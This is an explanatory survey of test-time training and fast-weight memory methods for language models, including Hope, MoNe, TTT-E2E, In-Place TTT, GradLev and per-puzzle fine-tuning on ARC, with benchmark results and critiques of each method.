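A *continuum memory system* replaces the usual feed-forward block of a Transformer, which holds much of what the model learned in training, with a chain of such blocks. Each block adds up its gradients over a set number of tokens, then updates its weights once. If three blocks update every 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, they change 16, 8 and 4 times over a document of 8,192 tokens. A block that never updates is an ordinary feed-forward block.

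The Titans memory trains on keys and values, while the continuum memory trains on the model's actual task, which for language is predicting the next token. That works for text because the next token always arrives. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts Hope to images, points out that a vision model would need another objective to learn from during use.

The slower blocks should retain patterns that hold across a long stretch of text, while the fast ones adapt to the current passage. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this protects against forgetting, because a slower block may still hold what a fast block has overwritten. They add that the fast block can then recover this knowledge through its starting values. But those values come from training at a slower level, so this works only while that level is still learning.

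Hope combines the continuum memory with a modified Titans module. Titans uses fixed matrices to produce the keys, values and gate settings, whereas Hope uses small memory networks that also update as the text arrives, using training targets they generate themselves. Only the matrix that produces queries stays fixed. The same sentence could cause a large write early in a document and a small one later, because both the memory's contents and the rule for writing to it have changed.

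Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope from scratch at two sizes. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it had a WikiText perplexity of 14.39 and an average accuracy of 58.0%, compared with 15.60 and 56.8% for Titans, 17.92 and 53.4% for a Transformer, and 18.42 and 55.6% for TTT layers. Removing the continuum memory raised Hope's average perplexity on language modelling from 12.24 to 13.04. Keeping the matrix that produces values fixed raised it to 13.90, so the self-modifying part contributed at least as much to ordinary language modelling as the continuum memory's range of speeds did.

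Hope still had the main weakness of fixed-size memories. With several similar items hidden in 16,000 tokens, a Transformer retrieved the right one 61.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% for Hope and 8.2% for Titans. A version of Hope that kept full attention and added the continuum memory scored 60.8%, about the same as the plain Transformer.

### Does Hope carry anything from one sequence to the next?

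The name "continual learning" suggests that it does, and two experiments come close to testing this. Both started from existing Llama 3 models. Behrouz and colleagues converted the feed-forward blocks into a continuum memory and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens.

In one experiment, models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English from material supplied during the test. When they learned one language at a time, Hope matched or outperformed the same base model relying only on its prompt. When they learned one language and then the other, the prompt-only model lost nearly everything it had learned, while Hope with three extra memory levels almost matched the prompt-only model's single-language results.

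The other experiment was a sorting task in which new categories, such as types of customer question to a bank, kept arriving. Hope did better than the prompt-only model and two methods designed for continual learning.

These results are evidence that the updated weights can hold earlier material while taking in later material. But the translation test is a single run through related tasks, followed by questions about those same tasks. The main description of the sorting test doesn't specify whether any blocks reset between batches. None of the paper's experiments measures how weights changed by one text affect the model's handling of a later, unrelated text.

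In one version of the paper's continuum memory, each block returns to its starting values when its stretch of context ends. More generally, Behrouz and colleagues write that knowledge acquired through test-time training and memorisation "does not persist once the current context is removed". An operator could leave the slow blocks unreset, but the published results don't show what would happen. In Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz and Mirrokni write of mitigating "or even completely avoiding" catastrophic forgetting, but in the paper Behrouz and colleagues conclude that the problem is not solved in general.

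There is little independent evidence on Hope, and Google has not released code or weights for it either. *HOPE*, by a developer who goes by smallhours19, is an unofficial version with 30.6 million parameters, trained on 0.3 billion bytes of text. It learned to predict text and could recall planted items from about 6,600 bytes back, but it needed measures the Hope paper does not mention to train stably. This shows that the published equations can produce a working model. The project's summary doesn't compare it with a Transformer or Titans, so it can't confirm Hope's advantage over them.

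### MoNe: a memory for a model that stays frozen

Titans and Hope both need compute-intensive training before they are useful. *MoNe* (Cho, Chae and colleagues, 2026), from Qualcomm, instead attaches a memory to an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, without changing any of the model's weights.

MoNe adds a small network to each of the model's 24 layers. Together, these networks hold about 14 million fast weights, which change as the model reads a document in 512-token segments. Cho and colleagues also add low-rank adapters and the settings of the update rule. They train these beforehand on how well the model answers questions after its memory has read a text, then freeze them so that only the fast weights change at inference. All the additions amount to 6.4% of the model's size.

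When a question arrives, its tokens query the memory, which returns a fixed number of extra keys and values. The frozen model's attention uses these alongside the question, without processing the document again.

MoNe also drops surprise as Titans defines it. It uses the same loss as linear attention, so the update does not depend on how wrong the memory was. What stays is instead controlled by a learned step size for each token, a momentum setting that depends on the segment's content, and a rescaling of the weights after every update. The rescaling keeps the overall magnitude of the weights constant, so new content reduces the share left for old content.

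The base model can take 32,000 tokens in its prompt. Cho and colleagues compared MoNe with putting the whole document in the prompt, and with retrieval, which searches the document for relevant passages and puts only those in the prompt:

| Accuracy at 128,000 tokens (%) | Whole document in prompt | Retrieval | MoNe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one planted item | 28 | 89 | 96 |
| Find one of four similar items | 0 | 71 | 94 |
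| Name the three most frequent words | 23 | 60 | 96 |

MoNe used about 80% less computation and memory at this length than processing the full prompt did. It was trained only on texts of up to 4,000 tokens but handled documents 32 times that length.

The comparison favours MoNe, however, because Cho and colleagues trained its adapters and settings on more than 200,000 synthetic examples of these same three tasks, while the other two methods used the base model unchanged. Some of the gap therefore comes from this training, which probably explains why MoNe scored 100% on frequent words even at 4,000 tokens, where the full prompt scored only 59%. The tests also cover only one small model and no natural documents. *Titan-Llama* (2026) also adds memory modules to a pre-trained model, replacing its long-range attention, and reports that this extends the usable context on some tasks.

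MoNe succeeded with a frozen model where Di Nepi and colleagues had found no benefit, but the two experiments tested different things. Di Nepi and colleagues looked for general improvement from many passes over a dataset. MoNe had to recall the contents of one document, which it had been trained to do.

After MoNe has processed a document, an operator can save the fast weights, reuse them for any number of questions, and update them as new text comes in. Two copies with identical Qwen weights, adapters and settings can therefore answer the same question differently if their fast weights come from different documents.

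## Can a language model keep training on the text it is reading?

TTT layers, Titans and MoNe all keep their memory in special components, most of which train on a loss of their own. A more direct approach is to keep training the language model itself, with the ordinary next-token loss, on the text it is reading. Dynamic evaluation did this without first preparing the model for it. TTT-E2E, which Tandon and colleagues released in December 2025, adds that preparation. "E2E" stands for end-to-end, because the inner and outer loops both directly optimize the next-token loss.

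### Starting weights that expect to change

Tandon and colleagues introduce the method with a deliberately weak model, a two-block Transformer with its attention layers removed. This model predicts the next token from the current one alone. It can learn that "York" often follows "New", but it can't use anything earlier in the text. When it also takes a gradient step after every token, it can retain information about earlier tokens only in its weights, which lets the researchers test how well the updates alone work as memory.

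There are two ways to train the starting weights *W*₀. Write ℓₜ(*W*) for the loss on token *t* when the model has weights *W*. Ordinary training minimises the average of

ℓₜ(*W*₀)

over all tokens, as if the weights would never move. Tandon and colleagues call this the naive loss, because during use the model abandons *W*₀ after the first step. Their alternative minimises the average of

ℓₜ(*W*ₜ₋₁)

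where *W*ₜ₋₁ are the weights after the updates on all the tokens before *t*. On texts of 128 tokens, updates from naive starting weights barely improved on no updates at all. Updates from the other starting weights brought the crippled model almost level with a Transformer that had full attention.

The one-weight model from the first section shows why the two losses favour different starting points. Suppose half of all texts contain only the example (input 1, answer 0) and the other half contain only (input 2, answer 10). The model takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, then processes the same example again.

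| Starting weight | Average loss before the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (best without updates) | 10 | 5.2 |
| 1 (best after one step) | 32.5 | 1.6 |

Texts of the second kind produce steep gradients, so one step repairs most of the error wherever the model starts. Texts of the first kind improve slowly, so it pays to start near their answer. A developer who looked only at the loss before the step would pick the wrong weight. (TTT-E2E is less extreme than this example, because it also counts the tokens that arrive before the first update.)

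As with a TTT layer, the outer loop has to trace the effect of *W*₀ through every update, which means taking gradients of gradients.

### The full method

Updating after every token is slow, and a single unusual token can move the weights far from useful values. TTT-E2E therefore updates once per 1,000 tokens. Like LaCT, it uses sliding-window attention to cover the tokens that the weights have not yet been trained on. Its window spans the last 8,000 tokens.

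For a long document, the model then works like this:

1. It processes 1,000 tokens with its current weights, looking back at most 8,000 tokens.
2. It averages the next-token loss over those 1,000 tokens.
3. It takes one gradient step, which changes only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network.
4. It continues with the new weights.

The same schedule applies to text the model generates. After it writes 1,000 tokens, it trains on them. A text shorter than 1,000 tokens triggers no update.

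The attention layers stay fixed because changing them in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. Each block that changes also has a second, fixed feed-forward layer to protect what the model learned in ordinary training. Tandon and colleagues made the feed-forward layers narrower throughout the network to keep the total number of parameters the same.

The choice to change a quarter of the layers came from an experiment with a 24-layer model of 760 million parameters. When only one or three layers changed, the model fell behind full attention as texts grew longer. With six it kept up, and with twelve it did about as well. The six layers hold 88 million changeable weights, about 12% of the model. An intermediate design with small memories in every layer had only 18 million changeable weights and took twice as long to process a prompt.

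That intermediate design also gives the cleanest evidence for the choice of loss. Replacing a TTT layer's private key-and-value loss with the next-token loss reduced the model's test loss from 2.819 to 2.806 on 8,000-token texts. The gain is small, a little over 1% in perplexity, but Tandon and colleagues treat any difference in loss above 0.001 as real.

### What the updates add on long texts

The main experiments used models with 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens. Training started on web texts of 8,000 tokens and finished on books cut to the length being tested, up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than a Transformer with full attention, by about the same margin at every length. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet did worse relative to full attention as the texts got longer. TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times faster than full attention on an H100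 chip.

NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026), a post by two of the method's developers, reports a 35-times speed-up at 2 million tokens. This figure measures only speed, and Tandon and colleagues report the model's loss only on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

TTT-E2E already leads full attention before its first update, so some of its lead can't come from learning during the text. Over the first 1,000 tokens, the two models perform the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a model with fixed weights has to be ready for every position in a long text, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the beginning. The gap becomes small towards the end of the text.

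Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, examined the published curves and found that the gap stays roughly constant over the first 8,000 tokens, though the model updates every 1,000. They also estimate that the 3-billion-parameter model needs 1.29 gigabytes of fast weights for each text it is processing, so at 8,000 tokens it carries about 50% more state than the plain Transformer. Lee and colleagues are promoting a rival method, but both points seem fair for short texts. The memory comparison reverses on long texts because, by the same arithmetic, the Transformer's cache would grow from 2.5 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens to about 40 gigabytes at 128,000, while TTT-E2E's state would not grow.

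A better test of the updates compares TTT-E2E with a model that has the same 8,000-token window but never updates its weights. At 128,000 tokens, that model had the highest loss of all the methods and TTT-E2E had the lowest. So the updates make up for what the window discards when the task is predicting the next word.

The lead over full attention is less certain to survive in a much larger model. It shrank as models grew to about 760 million parameters and as training grew to about 48 billion tokens, then roughly levelled off. It still declined slightly with model size, though Tandon and colleagues expect that decline to disappear. With an older training dataset, the lead also kept shrinking slightly as training tokens increased.

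### The missing passkey

In the passkey test, someone hides a number in a long stretch of irrelevant text and the model has to repeat it. These are the success rates of the 3-billion-parameter models, with one column added for comparison:

| Text length (tokens) | Full attention | Sliding window, no updates | TTT-E2E | Share of the text inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
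| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The last three columns are nearly identical. TTT-E2E appears to find the passkey when it lies in the final 8,000 tokens, and almost never otherwise. Judging by this test, more than a hundred weight updates preserved nothing of an earlier passkey. With a long random identifier in place of the number, TTT-E2E scored 0.03 at 128,000 tokens and full attention scored 0.64.

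The same model can predict the text better than full attention and still do so badly at retrieving a passkey because each update reduces the average loss over 1,000 tokens. A character's name, an author's habits of phrasing or the layout of a financial report comes up repeatedly, so many tokens push the weights in the same direction, and the change improves later predictions. A passkey appears only once, so it contributes a small part of one update. It doesn't help predict anything else in the text, and later updates can overwrite it. The outer loop doesn't help much either, because it adjusts the starting weights for average performance on web pages and books, which rarely repeat a random number from 100,000 tokens earlier.

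Lack of space probably doesn't explain the loss of detail. A text of 128,000 tokens takes up less than a megabyte as a file, and the fast weights take up more than a thousand times that. Tandon and colleagues present the loss as part of the design, because compression leaves out whatever seems irrelevant. This is reasonable for a novel, but with a contract or a medical record, the user may later ask about a detail that seemed irrelevant when the model read it.

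Other fast-weight memories have done better on such tests, including MoNe, which was trained for them, and the model in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*. But *Modular TTT* (2026) tested several designs at up to 1.45 billion parameters and concluded that its fast-weight memories were "not yet reliable exact-recall mechanisms".

SR-TTT tried to improve retrieval by sending surprising tokens to a small, exact attention cache, and its first version reported large gains. Swamynathan (2026) withdrew that claim about his own method in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*. The memory had to process some text before a planted item stood out as surprising, so items planted a tenth of the way into the text entered the cache at most 1% of the time. Even when he put the right tokens in the cache by hand, the model extracted less than 3% of the information it needed from them.

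### The price of preparation

Taking gradients of gradients slows training. On an H200 chip, TTT-E2E trained 3.4 times slower than full attention on 8,000-token texts, but 1.2 times faster on 128,000-token texts. Most training happens on short texts, so the slowdown matters more. FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation of attention, can't compute gradients of gradients, and Tandon and colleagues think a custom version would recover much of the lost speed.

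They also suggest starting from an ordinary pre-trained Transformer and adding the preparation only at the end, but they have not tried it. A separate method, In-Place TTT, does roughly this with an update that needs less compute.

### Adapting a model that already exists

Feng, Luo and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University wanted a method that could start from a released model (*In-Place Test-Time Training*, 2026). Every Transformer block already contains a feed-forward layer, which expands a token's list of numbers, processes it, and multiplies it by a final matrix to return it to its original size. In-Place TTT uses that final matrix as the fast weights in every sixth block and leaves attention unchanged.

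The model processes text in chunks, and chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens worked best. After each chunk it updates the matrix by

*W* ← *W* + *η* × (sum of *vz*ᵀ over the chunk)

where *z* is a token's expanded list, *v* is a target and *η* is the step size. This is the write-only rule of linear attention, which can't correct old entries but lets a GPU compute all the updates at once and add them up.

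The target is a learned mixture of the representations of nearby tokens, including the ones that follow. If a report mentions "Dr Okafor" early on, a memory that stored "Okafor" under "Dr" would make the right name more likely the next time "Dr" appeared, whereas storing "Dr" under "Dr" would not help. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that the representations of different tokens barely overlap and that the effects of unrelated text cancel out on average.

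The new components start close to zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the released one. It then needs further training, about 35 billion tokens in the case of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The control was the same model with the same further training and no updates during use. Both took RULER, a set of synthetic tests in which models retrieve, track and count items in long texts:

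| Text length (tokens) | Further training only (%) | With In-Place TTT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| 16,000 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| 64,000 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| 128,000 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| 256,000 | 41.7 | 43.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 points at 64,000 tokens and Qwen3-14B gained 2.7. These gains are modest, but the models avoid TTT-E2E's main weakness because they still have full attention and can look up a planted item directly. In a separate experiment with 4-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, Feng and colleagues limited attention to a sliding window. In-Place TTT raised the score at 8,000 tokens from 9.9% to 26.8%, recovering part of the gap to full attention without updates, which reached 38.1%.

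During evaluation of Qwen3-4B, the system also capped the size of each update to keep the accumulated change from growing too large on long texts. At the end of each document, the system resets the matrix to its trained values.

The method that Feng and colleagues call "drop-in" fits an existing architecture but still requires further training. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports that In-Place TTT lowered the RULER scores of all four released models tested, by 1.7 to 8.5 points on average. These models were trained on far fewer tokens than Feng and colleagues used, between 0.1 and 2 billion. Further training without test-time updates also lowered the scores of three of the four models, by 4.2 to 7.7 points, so the brief retraining itself probably caused most of the decline. Even so, In-Place TTT can't be expected to work on a released model after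 only brief retraining.

With the same small budgets, Ouyang and colleagues' own variant improved all four models, by 2.9 to 4.1 points. It differs in two ways. First, the target for each token is just the layer's representation of the next token. Second, the system reads the whole prompt before changing any weights, rather than adding up weight changes chunk by chunk during use. It then solves directly for the weight change that best fits the prompt's last 8,192 tokens, with a penalty on large changes, answers the question, and restores the original weights.

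The direct solution was essential. When Ouyang and colleagues applied the write-only rule to the whole prompt at once, Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 55.8% to 12.6%. Common patterns in the text accumulated in the matrix and obscured everything else. This was the same interference that spoiled the two-entry memory earlier, but on a much larger scale.

Their variant raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about real long documents from 25.6% to 31.2%. That is only 12 more correct answers out of 215, so chance may account for some of the gain.

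### A step after every token

TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT both update in chunks for speed. GradLev, which Liu and Liu published in September 2026, is an attempt to train models that update after every token.

Like ParaTTT, GradLev makes parallel training possible by guessing all the gradients in advance. But where ParaTTT starts from a crude guess and refines it, GradLev trains a second network to make the guess. For each training text:

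1. The helper network predicts, for all tokens at once, the gradient at the output of each changing layer.
2. The main model uses these predictions to compute its weights, and its own predictions, at every position.
3. It works backwards from its losses to find what the gradients would be with those weights.
4. Training adjusts the helper to bring its predictions closer to those gradients, while the main model trains on the next-token loss.

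If the helper predicts the gradients exactly, the result is identical to updating one token at a time. Liu and Liu confirmed this on a tiny network by supplying the correct gradients, and the two results agreed to about 16 decimal places. They also show that if the helper is imperfect, a small mismatch can in principle come with a large error in the weights, because mistakes at one token carry over to the next. After training, they discard the helper, and the model computes its real gradients one token at a time.

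The language-model experiment was small. A model of about 300 million parameters trained on 29.5 billion tokens, in texts of 1,024 tokens, with only the final feed-forward block changing:

| | No updates | Update every 256 tokens | GradLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | 2.5733 | 2.5726 | 2.5707 |
| Average accuracy on eight tasks (%) | 50.77 | 50.81 | 50.99 |

The fall in loss corresponds to a reduction of about a quarter of one per cent in perplexity. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between GradLev and no updates runs from −0.42 to +0.86 points, so there may be no improvement. Each method also had only one training run. GradLev's results show that this kind of parallel training is possible, but not yet that updating after every token is worthwhile. Liu and Liu describe the gains as modest and leave larger models to future work.

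### How far this has got

The largest model in any of these experiments is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 that Feng and colleagues adapted. TTT-E2E, which changes far more of the network and needs preparation throughout training, has been tested on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as the adapted Qwen3.

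No public documentation shows a widely used product that trains on its users' text in this way, but that is weak evidence about closed models, because their developers publish little about how they work. NVIDIA's post presents TTT-E2E as research, with code for others to try. In January 2026, the publication Transformer reported that telling a chat model it has done well does not change its weights. An essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes a competing bet that updating the weights from use may be unnecessary if context windows become long enough to hold months of work.

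Simpler fast-weight layers have been tried at larger scale. The Chinese company Moonshot used Gated DeltaNet, the linear memory with learned forgetting, in its model Kimi Linear. But Gated DeltaNet writes keys and values into a dedicated matrix and leaves the trained feed-forward layers unchanged.

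## What does fine-tuning a model on a single puzzle achieve?

Fine-tuning a model on a single puzzle is meant to help it with a task it can't yet do, whereas training on a long document helps it remember that document. In 2024 this method multiplied the scores of small language models on a well-known set of visual puzzles, and the winners of the 2024 and 2025 contests on those puzzles used it. In 2026, models that reason through a puzzle in writing have scored far higher, with no documented change to their weights.

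### An example puzzle

The puzzles belong to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a system can pick up a new rule from a few examples. A puzzle has two or more demonstrations, each with an input grid and an output grid, followed by a test input. The solver has to infer the rule and produce the missing output. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours. In this much smaller made-up puzzle, digits stand for colours and a slash separates the two rows:

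| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A | 3 0 0 / 3 3 0 | 0 0 3 / 0 3 3 |
| Demonstration B | 0 5 0 / 5 0 0 | 0 5 0 / 0 0 5 |
| Demonstration C | 2 0 0 / 0 0 4 | 0 0 2 / 4 0 0 |
| Test | 7 7 0 / 0 7 0 | ? |

The rule is to mirror each grid from left to right, so the answer is 0 7 7 / 0 7 0. Demonstration A also fits a rule that slides the coloured cells to the right edge, but demonstration B does not.

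The solver has two attempts to get every cell right. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that each puzzle has its own logic, so nobody can prepare for a particular one in advance. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the original set scored 97% and 98%. GPT-4o, a leading general model in 2024, solved 9% of the public validation puzzles.

### Making practice puzzles from three demonstrations

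Three demonstrations are very little to train on. Akyürek and colleagues got around this by turning each puzzle into many practice puzzles. They began with Llama 3 models that they had already fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles, so the models knew the format. For each test puzzle, their system then did the following:

1. It hid the output of one demonstration and used the other demonstrations as examples. This makes a practice puzzle with a known answer. The puzzle above gives three of these, or six counting both orders of the two remaining demonstrations.
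2. It made altered copies of the practice puzzles by rotating, flipping, shifting or enlarging the grids and swapping colours.
3. It trained a LoRA adapter on the practice puzzles, with the usual next-token loss on the output grids.
4. It solved several rotated and flipped versions of the real puzzle, reversed each change, and chose two answers by voting.
5. It started the next puzzle from the original weights, with a new adapter.

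The altered copies do not all follow the same rule. After a quarter turn, the puzzle above requires mirroring from top to bottom. An adapter that had learned only "mirror left to right" would get that copy wrong, so the training favours inferring the rule from the demonstrations. But all the copies involve mirroring, so the adapter only has to handle this small family of rules.

The voting has two rounds. The system finds the three most common answers within each type of rotation or flip, then submits the two most common answers across all of them as its two permitted attempts.

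Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 practice examples per puzzle and trained on them twice in batches of two, for at most 250 gradient steps. Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100 chip, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

### Which parts mattered

To see what each part contributed, Akyürek and colleagues ran a model with 1 billion parameters on 80 validation puzzles and left out one part at a time:

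| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the outputs of the example demonstrations | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single input-output pairs, not practice puzzles | 18 |
| No rotations, flips or other altered copies | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

Akyürek and colleagues report an overall rise from 5% to 29%, but these figures seem to be numbers of puzzles solved. They mention 29 solved puzzles in an appendix, and they describe a drop of 11 puzzles as 38%, which is right only if the total was 29. The final score would then be about 36%. The starting score is less certain because a chart in the paper implies a gain of 22 puzzles, not 24.

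Much of the benefit came from practising how to infer a rule from examples. Training on single pairs used the same grids, but the model solved 11 fewer puzzles. If the benefit came from memorising the demonstrations, training on them one by one should have worked nearly as well.

On the full set of 400 validation puzzles, test-time training with voting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. The best-known result, 53.0%, used BARC, another group's fine-tuned model of the same size. That group's own version of test-time training had reached 39.3%. Adding a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles raised the score to 61.9%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%. The same combination scored 47.5% on hidden puzzles, which Akyürek and colleagues suggest differed more from the training data. They also acknowledge that they tuned the method's settings on the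 80 puzzles in the table, and that Llama 3's original training data may have included the public puzzles.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since even the paper's own comparison table included OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, at 82.8%. But the large gap in scores between the same weights with and without 250 gradient steps still matters, because a test of the released weights alone would have missed most of what an operator could get from them.

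### Separate and shared adapters

Akyürek and colleagues tried the same approach on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 tasks in ordinary language, such as putting adjectives in the right order or recommending similar films. Each task came with ten worked examples. For each task, they trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with no preliminary fine-tuning, on 40 random orderings of the examples.

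The model averaged 50.5% with the ten examples in its prompt and no weight changes. Test-time training raised this to 57.8%. Training on single pairs reached only 51.5%, so most of the gain again depended on the practice-puzzle format. Scores rose by at least two points on 12 of the 27 tasks and fell by that much on only two. The score for matching brackets improved the most, while the score for evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest this may be because such expressions need step-by-step calculation, which training on final answers does not teach.

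Training one adapter on all tasks together, instead of one per task, led to seven fewer solved puzzles on ARC but a higher average score on BIG-Bench Hard. ARC puzzles all look alike, so a shared adapter is trained on conflicting rules in the same format. One puzzle may require a mirrored grid and the next a rotated one. In BIG-Bench Hard, the instructions make it obvious which task is which, and training on some tasks improves results on others. For instance, training on putting five objects in order also helped with ordering three.

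Training a shared adapter also requires having all the test tasks at once, and it lets one task affect the answer to another. In a contest this is only a design choice, but it would matter more if the tasks came from different users.

### The contest winners of 2024 and 2025

ARC Prize is an annual contest in which teams submit programs that must solve hidden puzzles without internet access. The organisers, Chollet and colleagues, credit test-time training with the top scores in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 winners, a team called the ARChitects, scored 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the original set. Their language model wrote grids as text, trained on the demonstrations of the test puzzles, and ranked its candidate answers by how probable they were in several rotated and flipped views.

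In 2025, the ARChitects changed their system to train separately on each puzzle. They list this as one of three changes that briefly took them to the top of the leaderboard in July, which fits the result that separate adapters work better on ARC.

The 2025 contest used a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. At least two people had solved each puzzle, but AI systems did far worse than on the original set. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% at about $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new kind of model, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%, also with test-time training. NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 system and added a very large collection of synthetic puzzles, so its score does not show how much test-time training contributed.

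Other teams have used the same idea with different models. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that trains a small LoRA adapter for each unseen puzzle. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses no language and treats each puzzle as the task of turning one image into another. Its model trains from scratch on ARC data alone, then adapts to each new puzzle by test-time training.

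### CompressARC: no training before the puzzle

Liao and Gu went further with CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025. For each puzzle, the system creates a network with random weights and trains it on that puzzle alone. According to Chollet and colleagues, the network has only 76,000 parameters.

CompressARC relies on the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that lets you write down the data in the fewest bits. In the example puzzle, the three output grids have 18 cells in total. With ten possible colours per cell, storing the grids directly takes about 60 bits. If the description includes the rule "mirror left to right", the outputs can be worked out from the inputs and need no further bits. The rule "slide to the right" is about as short, but it gets parts of B and C wrong, so the description would also need a list of corrections.

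CompressARC uses gradient descent instead of searching through written rules like these. Its loss combines the network's errors in reproducing the puzzle with an estimate of the information needed to reproduce it. The network also fills in the missing output, and is more likely to do so correctly if it has found a compact description of the demonstrations.

The system solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a consumer graphics card, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Those scores are low by current standards, but the network that attempted each puzzle had been trained on no other puzzle. Its prior knowledge is in its design, which treats different colours and orientations alike. It is the extreme case of weights that change during inference, because all of the training happens after the system receives the puzzle.

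### The 2026 results

The ARC Prize Foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Four teams passed 85%, the target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules.

Neither the report nor the team's press release makes clear what part weight updates played. The press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (Gerer, 2026), describes a system that used open-source AI and worked offline. The release links to the team's code and paper but does not mention weight updates. Faisal attributes the year's progress partly to "test-time adaptation", which can mean gradient steps, searching for a program, or revising a written answer. The 91.25% result is therefore not yet evidence for or against test-time training.

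Another 2026 entry allows a closer comparison. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, ran three open models under the contest's limits, which are 12 hours on four L4 chips for 240 hidden puzzles. That comes to three minutes per puzzle. These are their scores on the 120 puzzles used for interim scoring:

| Model | How it adapts to a puzzle | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model, as released | Trains an adapter on the puzzle | 28.96 |
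| The same model after more training on real puzzles | Trains an adapter on the puzzle | 33.06 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Written reasoning and a program checked on the demonstrations | 44.03 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (125 billion parameters, 6 billion active per token) | Written reasoning with a tool that checks programs | 56.67 |

Within the same time limit, the two reasoning models did much better than the model that retrains on every puzzle, but they are also much larger. Before Nguyen and Trinh improved how they ran it, Qwen3.8-27B scored 26.81%, about the same as the released NVARC model, which has less than a sixth as many parameters. Training on each puzzle may therefore still be a good choice when the model has to be small.

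More training before the contest did not reliably help the small model. Most of its gain came from further training on 1,920 real puzzles, and the rest came from a better schedule on the four chips. Nguyen and Trinh also built 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, but no version trained on synthetic puzzles did better than the one trained only on real puzzles.

### Are weight updates necessary?

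General-purpose models have now nearly exhausted both puzzle sets. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists these scores from November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 |

No public documentation shows any of these models changing its weights while it solves a puzzle, though for closed models that is weak evidence. Clearer evidence came in late 2025, when a company called Poetiq wrote software that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly improve its answers. The score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq's software ran on top of a commercial service and had no part in training the model, so the whole gain came from extra work with the model as Google supplied it.

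A system can adapt to an ARC puzzle without updating its weights. A reasoning model can write down a guess, test it against the demonstrations and keep the result in its context, whereas a gradient step stores something about the puzzle in the weights. Both methods use extra computation on the individual puzzle. Weight updates were a very effective way to use it for the small models of 2024, which answered without written reasoning.

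Despite the high scores, it is unclear whether a model can learn any unfamiliar skill this way. Chollet and colleagues argue that current reasoning models do well where their training already covers the relevant knowledge. They also warn that the puzzles used to test commercial models have passed through those companies' systems and may have leaked. The contest's final scores come from a separate private set, so a commercial model's 95% and Chen's 91.25% are not directly comparable. None of these results shows what would happen if a strong reasoning model also trained on each puzzle.

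### Learning from a majority vote

An ARC puzzle comes with solved examples to train on. Most problems don't, so the system needs another training signal. Reinforcement learning uses a reward, which is a score for each of the model's own attempts. Training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

*TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) computes a reward without knowing the right answers. The model attempts a problem many times, and the method treats the most common final answer as correct. Attempts that reached this answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The system then updates the weights and repeats the process with the updated model.

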